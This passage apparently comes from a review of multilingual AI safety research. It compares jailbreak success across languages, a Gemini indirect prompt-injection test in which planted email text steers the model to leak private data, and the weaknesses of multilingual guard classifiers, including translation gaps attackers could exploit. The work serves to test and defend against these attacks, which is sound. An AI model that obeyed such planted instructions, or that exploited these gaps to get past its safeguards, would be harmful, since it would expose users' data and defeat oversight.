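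Poor translation is another possible cause of the family pattern. Families with high bypass rates also tend to have more degenerate translations, which are too broken to convey the request properly. If these translations change how models answer, they could produce the same ranking of families in every model. They can't easily explain why the ranking varies between models that receive the same text, and Migone found that this variation remained significant after every control. The study is therefore better evidence that models have different weak spots than that any one family is inherently more dangerous.

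The bypass rate is also poor evidence about which model is safest. Migone used the same answers to calculate it under three ways of conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between them.

Testing only the requests that a model refused in English can change which of two models looks safer in translation. In an invented example, model A refuses 50 easy requests and 40 hard ones in English, while model B refuses only the 50 easy ones. When those requests are translated, A fails to refuse 5 easy and 20 hard ones, and B fails to refuse 10 easy ones. If each model's failure rate covers everything it refused in English, A looks worse, at 28% compared with 20%. If both rates cover only the requests that both models refused in English, A looks better, at 10% compared with 20%. The first calculation penalizes A for refusing more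 requests in English, because its rate then includes hard requests that B's rate leaves out.

### Models that are less safe in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. They sent each of MultiJail's requests ten times to every configuration, collecting about 1.9 million answers.

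The number is less striking given that the 61 configurations come from only 16 models, each configuration being one model at one setting for how random its answers are. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six. All 16 Grok configurations show the reversal, as do all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. DeepSeek's reversal has little practical importance because only about 3% of its answers are unsafe overall. Grok's is large, with its configurations averaging 22.0% unsafe answers in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from earlier work.

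Poor comprehension doesn't explain Grok's results. Only 2.2% of its answers showed that it had failed to understand the language, and after a correction for these, English remained 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than every low-resource language. In other tests, Llama 70B was also less safe in English than in several of the languages in the table above, and Atil and colleagues found that English was among the least safe languages for Claude Sonnet 4 but the safest for the open models they tested.

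One possible reason is that the MultiJail requests were written in English, so their wording may work best in that language. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because 22 of 53 configurations showed a reversal on XSafety, a different set of requests. But XSafety also relies on translation, so that result doesn't rule this explanation out. Eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations showed a reversal on XSafety than on MultiJail, which suggests that the choice of requests has some influence.

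To find out why safety varies, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. In their version, the language models are the students and a safe answer is a correct one. The method assigns a score to each of several influences:

- **Robustness** is how reliably a model refuses harmful requests in general.
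- **Prompt difficulty** is how hard a request is to refuse in English, judged across all the models.
- **Language difficulty** is how much harder, or easier, all requests become in a given language.
- **The prompt-specific gap** is any extra difficulty that one request has in one language.

The calculation subtracts the three kinds of difficulty from the robustness and converts the result into a probability. If a model's robustness is 3 and a request's difficulty is 1, the result is 2, which means an 88% chance of a safe answer in English. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request, the chance falls to 82%. If this request is a further 1.5 harder in Swahili, the chance falls to 50%. Two more terms account for models that are unusually weak or strong in one language and for requests that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones more sharply than others do.

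The method can separate these influences because every model receives every request in every language. If nearly all the models do worse on all the Swahili requests, the method assigns Swahili a higher difficulty, but if they do worse on just one, it assigns that request a prompt-specific gap. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 requests whose results were most similar across languages and assumed that most other gaps were close to zero. They picked the 40 by a rule of thumb, but the reversal doesn't depend on the choice of English as the reference language. English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations when each of the other nine was the reference.

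About 44% of the remaining requests were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were often in requests about theft, property crime and weapons. Low-resource languages therefore cause more failures on particular requests, even though some models are safer in them on average. This is compatible with Migone's results, because a bypass rate includes new failures but not improvements. Most of Migone's languages are also much rarer than MultiJail's three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

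### How much translation quality matters

A bad translation can garble an attack or turn it into a harmless request that the model should answer, and that answer then looks like a successful attack. Native speakers checked 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts for Zhang and colleagues. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. One translation had changed hot-wiring a car to warming it up.

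Such errors can distort individual results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. The speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12, such as references to American institutions.

Marx and Dunaiski reach a different conclusion, calling translation quality "the critical factor" in low-resource languages. Their evidence comes from conversations that spread a harmful aim over several messages. They first used Google Translate to run 55 such conversations with seven models. Native speakers then corrected the opening messages and continued the conversations themselves with three of the models. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

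| Language | Automated | Human testers | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski report that the average rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. The 75.8% figure is higher than the simple average of the five languages, 72.1%, perhaps because some languages contributed more conversations.

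The English row is the most informative because the English conversations needed no translation. Human testers still raised the success rate by 15.3 points, a larger gain than in Zulu or Xhosa. They were encouraged to adapt to the model's answers, while the automated version sent a fixed list of messages. Much of the gain in the other languages probably comes from adapting too. The choice of models may also have raised the human success rates, because the automated averages appear to cover all seven models, while the human tests left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was generally the hardest to jailbreak.

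The testers' skill also mattered. Success rates ranged from 29% to 79% among the Zulu speakers and from 37% to 74% among the Xhosa speakers, while one person did all the Swahili tests. To measure the effect of translation alone, testers would have to correct every message without changing its approach and send both versions to the same models.

The evidence that translation quality matters is somewhat stronger for these conversations. In the automated test, models gave more nonsensical or unrelated answers in Zulu and Xhosa, the two languages with the worst translation scores. A low attack success rate in these languages is therefore weak evidence of strong safeguards. MultiJail probably shows a weaker effect because speakers found no notable problem in almost nine in ten of the translations they checked, so quality varied less.

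The conversations themselves favour English, since Marx and Dunaiski took them from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded in that language.

### Injections planted in data

These tests all measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it follows injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* argues that even a model with perfect safety training could obey a planted instruction, because the instruction looks legitimate. So if a model often fails to refuse harmful requests in Zulu, that doesn't imply it would follow an injection in Zulu.

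In the main scenario of the Google report, a user asks Gemini to summarize some emails, one of which contains an attacker's text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a specific function with the user's private information in the correct format. This measure avoids the scoring problems of the jailbreak tests, because a confused or incoherent answer counts as a failed attack.

Translation made 74% of the injections less successful, but that figure doesn't measure how far their success rates fell. The researchers had used automated search to find the wordings that worked best on Gemini, and translation discards some of that tuning. An attacker who ran the search directly in German might do just as well as in English. Some of the weaker injections worked better after translation, but this may be partly chance, because an injection that almost never works has little room to get worse.

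The test used Gemini 2.0, an older model, and four languages with plenty of training text. In a low-resource language, a model might follow injections less reliably because it understands them less well, but it might also be worse at noticing that an instruction is out of place. The language of the page around an injection can matter too. The labelling scheme in *Disentangling Language Effects* includes a category for answers in which a model declines because a retrieved page is in another language. Such refusals would stop some injections but also some ordinary tasks.

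In Muhtadi and Tazwar's test, models without the detector were about 16% less likely to follow a planted instruction in Bangla than in English. As a rough estimate, a guard would cancel that advantage by missing only about 20% more attacks in Bangla than in English (for example, 12% instead of 10%), if the attacks it misses are typical of the rest.

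## Tests of guards built for many languages

A developer can extend a guard to more languages by translating text into English before passing it to an English classifier, or by training the guard on more languages. The training can include every language the guard has to cover or only a few, which may also improve detection in related languages. OmniGuard and semantic codebooks instead use a model that already represents translations of the same text similarly. SEALGuard, BabelGuard and BanglaShield's classifier are trained for particular languages or rules, and their scores are high partly because their tests resemble their training data.

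The same caution applies to the guards in this section, because their developers ran most of the tests. The guards are all content guards except Sentra-Guard, which looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### Translating before classifying

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a guard with three stages. A language detector sends English text straight to the classifier and everything else to a translator first. The translator is mBART-50, which could already translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that it had seen little harmful text, so they used Google's service to translate about 39,000 responses to harmful prompts into 132 languages and fine-tuned mBART-50 to translate them back. The classifier, a language model with three billion parameters, writes a few sentences of reasoning and then a verdict.

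The system was tested on 500 responses from a model without safety restrictions, which were labelled by a vote among several other models and then translated into the same languages.

| Test text | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 4% | 1% |
| Other languages, combined | 70% | 35% | 23% |

The classifier reads English in both rows and judges the same 500 responses, so the loss must come from translation or language detection. A simple model shows how large the damage is. Suppose that a share q of the translations keep their meaning, and that the rest are so garbled that the classifier flags a fixed share g of them, whether the original was harmful or not. Then

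recall: 0.96q + g(1 − q) = 0.65

false-positive rate: 0.01q + g(1 − q) = 0.23.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.95q = 0.42, so q is about 0.44 and g is about 0.40. The system performs as if 44% of the texts came through translation intact and the classifier guessed on the rest. Real translations lose meaning by degrees, but the calculation explains why both error rates rise. Translation makes some harmful texts sound innocent and some harmless ones sound alarming.

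The test texts went through two translations, Google's and then mBART's. A real user's message would go through only one, which should help, but it might contain slang that wasn't in the translator's training data.

X-Guard was most accurate in Hindi, at 85%. Its accuracy was 72% in Swahili, 70% in Zulu, 59% in Yoruba and 54% in Bambara. Since 273 of the 500 responses are unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would reach 55%. Scarce training text can't explain all the weak results, because accuracy was only 70% in French and 71% in Spanish. Llama Guard 3, which processes French without translating it, reached 87% on the same French responses. Llama Guard 3 supports seven languages other than English. X-Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 in Hindi, Thai, German and Portuguese but less accurate in French, Spanish and Italian. A developer might therefore get better results by translating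 only the languages that the guard handles badly without translation.

In one of Upadhayay and Behzadan's examples, the classifier receives a mistranslated message. The original, in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, is a request for ways to set fire to a local government office. The translation moves the scene to the Gaza Strip and changes the plan to relocating the office. The classifier flags the text only because the translation keeps a closing remark about damaging a building's foundations. If the translator had lost that remark too, the message would probably have passed.

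In another example, the language detector mistakes two harmless Maithili questions for a single Hindi passage, and the translator merges them into a meaningless sentence about transport. The same errors could remove a harmful question from the translation.

That second example comes from a test of mixed-language prompts, which place a question in one language between questions in others. X-Guard splits such a prompt by language and translates each piece separately. On 100 of these prompts, half of them harmful, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. Splitting works when each sentence is in a single language, but people who mix languages often switch within a sentence, so the prompt can't be divided cleanly for translation.

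Upadhayay and Behzadan call their system a proof of concept. They warn that it needs substantial computing power and that the translator adds a second point of failure.

### A fast translator with few languages tested

*Sentra-Guard* also translates prompts into English, but its developers report an average processing time of only 47 milliseconds. It then compares the translated prompt with known attacks, runs a trained classifier, and uses a third model to score how well the text fits the description "harmful". It adds the three scores with fixed weights and blocks the prompt if the total reaches a threshold.

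The developers claim that their guard covers more than 100 languages, and they tested it in five widely used ones. The table shows the share of attacks the guard detected for each model it protected.

| Protected model | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 98.7% | – | 97.5% | – |
| Gemini Flash | – | – | 98.2% | – | 96.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.5% | 98.1% | – | – | – |
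| Mistral 7B | 96.5% | – | 96.2% | 94.3% | – |

False-positive rates range from 0.6% to 2.1%. For any one protected model, detection is at most 2.2 points lower in another language than in English. A filter that checks a prompt before the model receives it should detect the same share of attacks whichever model it protects, but detection in English differs by three points between Claude and Mistral. The prompts or the scoring therefore probably differed from row to row.

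The near-perfect English results may also be unreliable. The developers report missing one attack out of 24,145, but they say they set aside only 15% of their main dataset for testing. The dataset's name, HarmBench-28K, suggests that it has about 28,000 prompts, so 15% would be about 4,200. Most of the attacks in the test may therefore have come from the data used to build the system.

In the published times, prompts in other languages take only 2 to 6 milliseconds longer than English ones with the same protected model, which is remarkably little for machine translation. The drawback is that the system then cuts every prompt to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, so an attack later in the text doesn't reach the classifier.

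The Sentra-Guard paper acknowledges that translation may lose an attack's meaning in low-resource or heavily mixed text. Its security analysis also assumes that the translator is trustworthy, so it doesn't cover attackers who look for wording that the translator garbles but the protected model understands. Such wording is most likely to exist in languages that the protected model handles much better than the translator does.

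### Training on 13 languages and testing on others

Bansal and Mishra (2025), of the security company Repello AI, test in *CREST* whether a guard trained on a few languages also works in similar ones. They started from XLM-R, a small model pretrained on text in 100 languages. To find out which languages XLM-R represents similarly, they translated the requests in MultiJail into all 100, ran them through the model and averaged the resulting lists of numbers for each language. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the languages into eight groups based on these averages.

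Bansal and Mishra chose 13 languages with plenty of text, one or two from each group: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. They translated an English safety dataset with 30,000 training examples into the other 12 languages and trained two versions of the guard, Base and Large (560 million parameters).

The paper tests both versions of the guard on six English benchmarks translated into 11 languages that the guard was not trained on. It calls these languages low-resource, although one of them, Thai, counts as mid-resource in other work. The Large version's average F1 ranges from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, compared with 86.3 in English, so the largest average drop is only 3.7 points.

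The separate benchmarks are less reassuring. RedTeam2k contains only harmful requests, so a guard's F1 on it doesn't reflect false alarms. JBB-Behaviors has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, and a guard that flagged all 200 would still have an F1 of 66.7.

| Language | Average F1, six benchmarks | F1, RedTeam2k | F1, JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 82.8 | 78.1 |
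| Slovenian | 86.3 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 88.4 | 68.6 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 87.6 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 81.8 | 74.4 |

If RedTeam2k contains no harmless texts, CREST's F1 scores mean that it catches 79% of the harmful requests in Thai and 71% in English. On JBB-Behaviors, however, its Thai score is barely better than a guard would get by flagging everything. CREST therefore seems to keep its average up in some unseen languages partly by flagging more text, whether harmful or harmless. Bansal and Mishra report only F1 for these languages, so a developer can't tell how many legitimate Thai or Hausa requests the guard would block.

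The evidence for the language groups is mixed. On six Indian languages, a guard trained only on Hindi data averaged 86.3, and one trained only on Chinese data averaged 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard scored higher, but by less than a point. Training on both languages raised the average in both groups. In the Indian languages, however, the score on JBB-Behaviors fell from 72.4 with Hindi alone to 69.9 with both, another sign that some of the gain comes from flagging more. Showing that the grouping matters would require a comparison with 13 languages chosen some other way.

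Bansal and Mishra found that a guard trained on Hindi did about as well as guards trained on the target language in Assamese and Sindhi, the two languages where they made this comparison. In Assamese, the Hindi-trained guard scored 83.9 and the Assamese-trained guard scored 84.7. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard scored 86.1 and the Sindhi-trained guard scored 85.6. This kind of transfer is useful for languages with no safety data, but the test texts in both languages were machine translations, which may be easier for a guard trained on other machine translations.

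Results are worse on text that didn't start as a translation. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set about culture-specific harms, the Large version scored 56.8, well below the Base version's 69.4 and PolyGuard's 75.7. Bansal and Mishra see this as evidence of a gap between translated tests and real text. On IndicSafe, which has original text in Indian languages, the Large version scored only slightly lower on the originals (81.8) than on their English translations (84.9).

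On CSRT, a set of mixed-language requests, CREST scored highest of the guards tested in its paper, with 92.5 for the Large version and 93.2 for Base. However, CSRT doesn't usefully measure false alarms.

The main attraction of CREST is that it takes little compute to run. Bansal and Mishra say it runs more than ten times as fast as large guards, and it adds no translation step. They have released only the Base version, so outsiders can't check the Large version's better scores. Base averages 77.7 in Thai and 79.1 in Hausa, against 83.7 in English.

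### Training on every target language

Qwen3Guard covers the most languages of the guards that rely on broad training. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) lists its coverage as 119 languages and its training data as more than 1.19 million examples. In the published scores the paper compares on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 is 74.2 for the smallest version, 78.1 for the middle one and 77.6 for the largest. These scores cover 17 languages, so they don't measure how well the guard works in the other hundred or so.

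Qwen3Guard's developers produced those figures, but others have checked some of them. The team behind Shieldstral, a competing guard, measured 78.1 for the largest version of Qwen3Guard on a slightly different sample, averaging its strict and loose settings (Lenin and colleagues). Bai and colleagues, who also built a competitor, got good results from Qwen3Guard's strict setting on the benchmark's prompts. Competitors have no reason to overstate Qwen3Guard's performance, though they may not tune it carefully.

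*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an input guard trained on 1.26 million synthetic prompts in 46 languages. Its developer, Astroware AI, balanced safe and unsafe prompts in each language so that the classifier can't treat a foreign script as a sign of danger. On the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, the 0.8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 86.1 and the 4-billion-parameter version has 88.0. PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on data from the same source as the test, has 87.1. HaloGuard 1.0 therefore performs similarly with a much smaller model, but F1 scores alone can't show how much balancing the languages contributed.

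HaloGuard 2.0 checks responses while the protected model is still generating them. After every token, it estimates the probability that the response so far is unsafe. The multilingual version stops the response when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675. Lenin and colleagues trained this version in two steps, the first on about 1.06 million responses in 17 languages from PolyGuard's training data. The result was poor, with an F1 of 64.9 and a miss rate of 31.7% on PolyGuardPrompts.

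In the second step, they used the guard's failures on PolyGuardPrompts as seeds to generate new training examples. They fine-tuned a copy of the guard on these examples and averaged its weights with the original's. F1 rose to 83.1, the miss rate dropped to 7.5%, and the false-positive rate fell from 8.3% to 6.1%.

The benchmark therefore helped shape the training data for the guard it measures. Lenin and colleagues checked that none of its prompt-response pairs appear in the first training set, but the corrective examples imitate the kinds of cases the guard got wrong. PolyGuardPrompts contains the same 1,709 conversations in each of its 17 languages, so an example modelled on one failure could raise the score in all 17. It is unknown how much of the 18-point gain would carry over to new conversations. For their English guard, they chose the stopping rule on half of the test data and scored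 it on the other half, which lowered F1 by only 0.3, but this check doesn't cover the corrective examples. Their five-point lead over Qwen3Guard therefore doesn't come from a fair comparison.

The average of 83.1 also conceals large differences between languages.

| Language | F1 | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.1 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Ten other European languages | 85.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% |
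| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 83.1 | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Arabic | 82.7 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Thai | 73.9 | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Hindi | 64.2 | 22.2% | 12.8% |

The test has about 284 harmful responses in each language. The guard misses about 13 of them in English and 63 in Hindi. Hindi is one of 17 languages but accounts for more than a sixth of all the misses. The guard was trained on Hindi, so training on a language doesn't guarantee good results in it. Hindi isn't especially hard to screen in general, since it was X-Guard's best language, though on a different test.

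The guard may also judge the question instead of the answer in languages other than English, because the correction for this weakness used only English answers. Before the correction, the English guard mostly ignored the answer. Given a harmful and a harmless answer to the same question, it judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Lenin and colleagues then added English answers that start harmlessly and marked where the harm begins. Their data in other languages has no such marks and treats every harmful answer as harmful from its first token. PolyGuardPrompts would not reveal whether the guard still relies on the question if harmful answers mostly follow harmful questions.

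HaloGuard 2.0 needs little computing power. On one high-end graphics chip checking 64 responses at once, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response. It runs alongside the protected model, so it may add no noticeable delay. However, the user sees any harmful text that appears before the guard reacts, and the three-token rule lets through harmful answers of one or two tokens. Each training example is in a single language, which its developers say leaves text that mixes languages only partly covered.

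### Setting a threshold for each language

HaloGuard 2.0's multilingual version applies the same decision rule to all 17 languages. It misses harmful content and raises false alarms at higher rates in Hindi than in English, so a separate threshold for Hindi would probably reduce the misses only by adding false alarms.

Separate thresholds also require a good deal of harmless text. If the true false-positive rate is 1%, the margin of error in a sample of n harmless texts is about

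1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ n).

To keep the margin within half a percentage point, a developer needs about 1,500 harmless texts per language, or roughly 26,000 for 17 languages and 180,000 for 119. Someone who reads each language has to confirm that the texts are harmless, and the developer also needs attacks in each language to find out what the new threshold misses. Benchmark texts are a poor substitute for an application's own traffic, as NeuralTrust's results show.

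Mixed text causes a further problem because it is unclear which language's threshold applies. Suppose a guard flags English text that scores above 0.6 and Hindi text that scores above 0.4. It would catch a Hindi injection that scores 0.5 in a Hindi email. If an attacker puts the same sentence into a long English email, the language detector may label the whole text English, and the injection passes even if its score stays at 0.5. Mixed text is common among the web pages that Chen and colleagues collected.

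The developer could split the text and apply a threshold to each piece, as X-Guard does with its translations. But the language of a short piece is harder to identify, and each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. Romanized text is a particular risk because a detector that has learned Hindi only in Devanagari may mistake Hindi in Latin letters for English or another language.

### Rejecting unsupported languages

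A developer can also refuse any text in a language that the guard doesn't support. If the language detector works, the miss rate in those languages drops to zero, but the false-positive rate rises to 100%.

Whether it is worthwhile to reject all messages in unsupported languages depends on how common attacks are. In a hypothetical example, an application receives 2,000 such messages a day, and two of them are attacks. If the guard screened these messages, it would miss 40% of the attacks. Rejecting them all would stop an average of 0.8 more attacks a day, but it would also turn away 1,998 legitimate messages. Their senders may have no other language to use, and many would be speakers of low-resource languages, whom multilingual guards are supposed to serve.

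Rejection also depends on the language detector, which makes mistakes. It might turn away someone writing in a regional dialect of a supported language. An attacker can put an attack inside a text that is mostly in a supported language, or write it in Latin letters so that the detector misidentifies its language. A rule that blocks whole scripts is easier to enforce but catches none of these cases.

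Blocking text in unsupported languages does the least harm where few people have a legitimate reason to use another language, such as in an internal tool for a company that works only in English. Even there, a tool that reads web pages or outside email will come across harmless text in many languages. For prompt injection, a less drastic option is to limit what the assistant may do after reading unsupported text. The assistant could still summarize a Zulu web page, but would need the user's approval before sending a message or opening a private file. This limits the damage from a missed injection without shutting out the page's author or readers. It does little when a user types a harmful question, because the assistant's answer is itself harmful.
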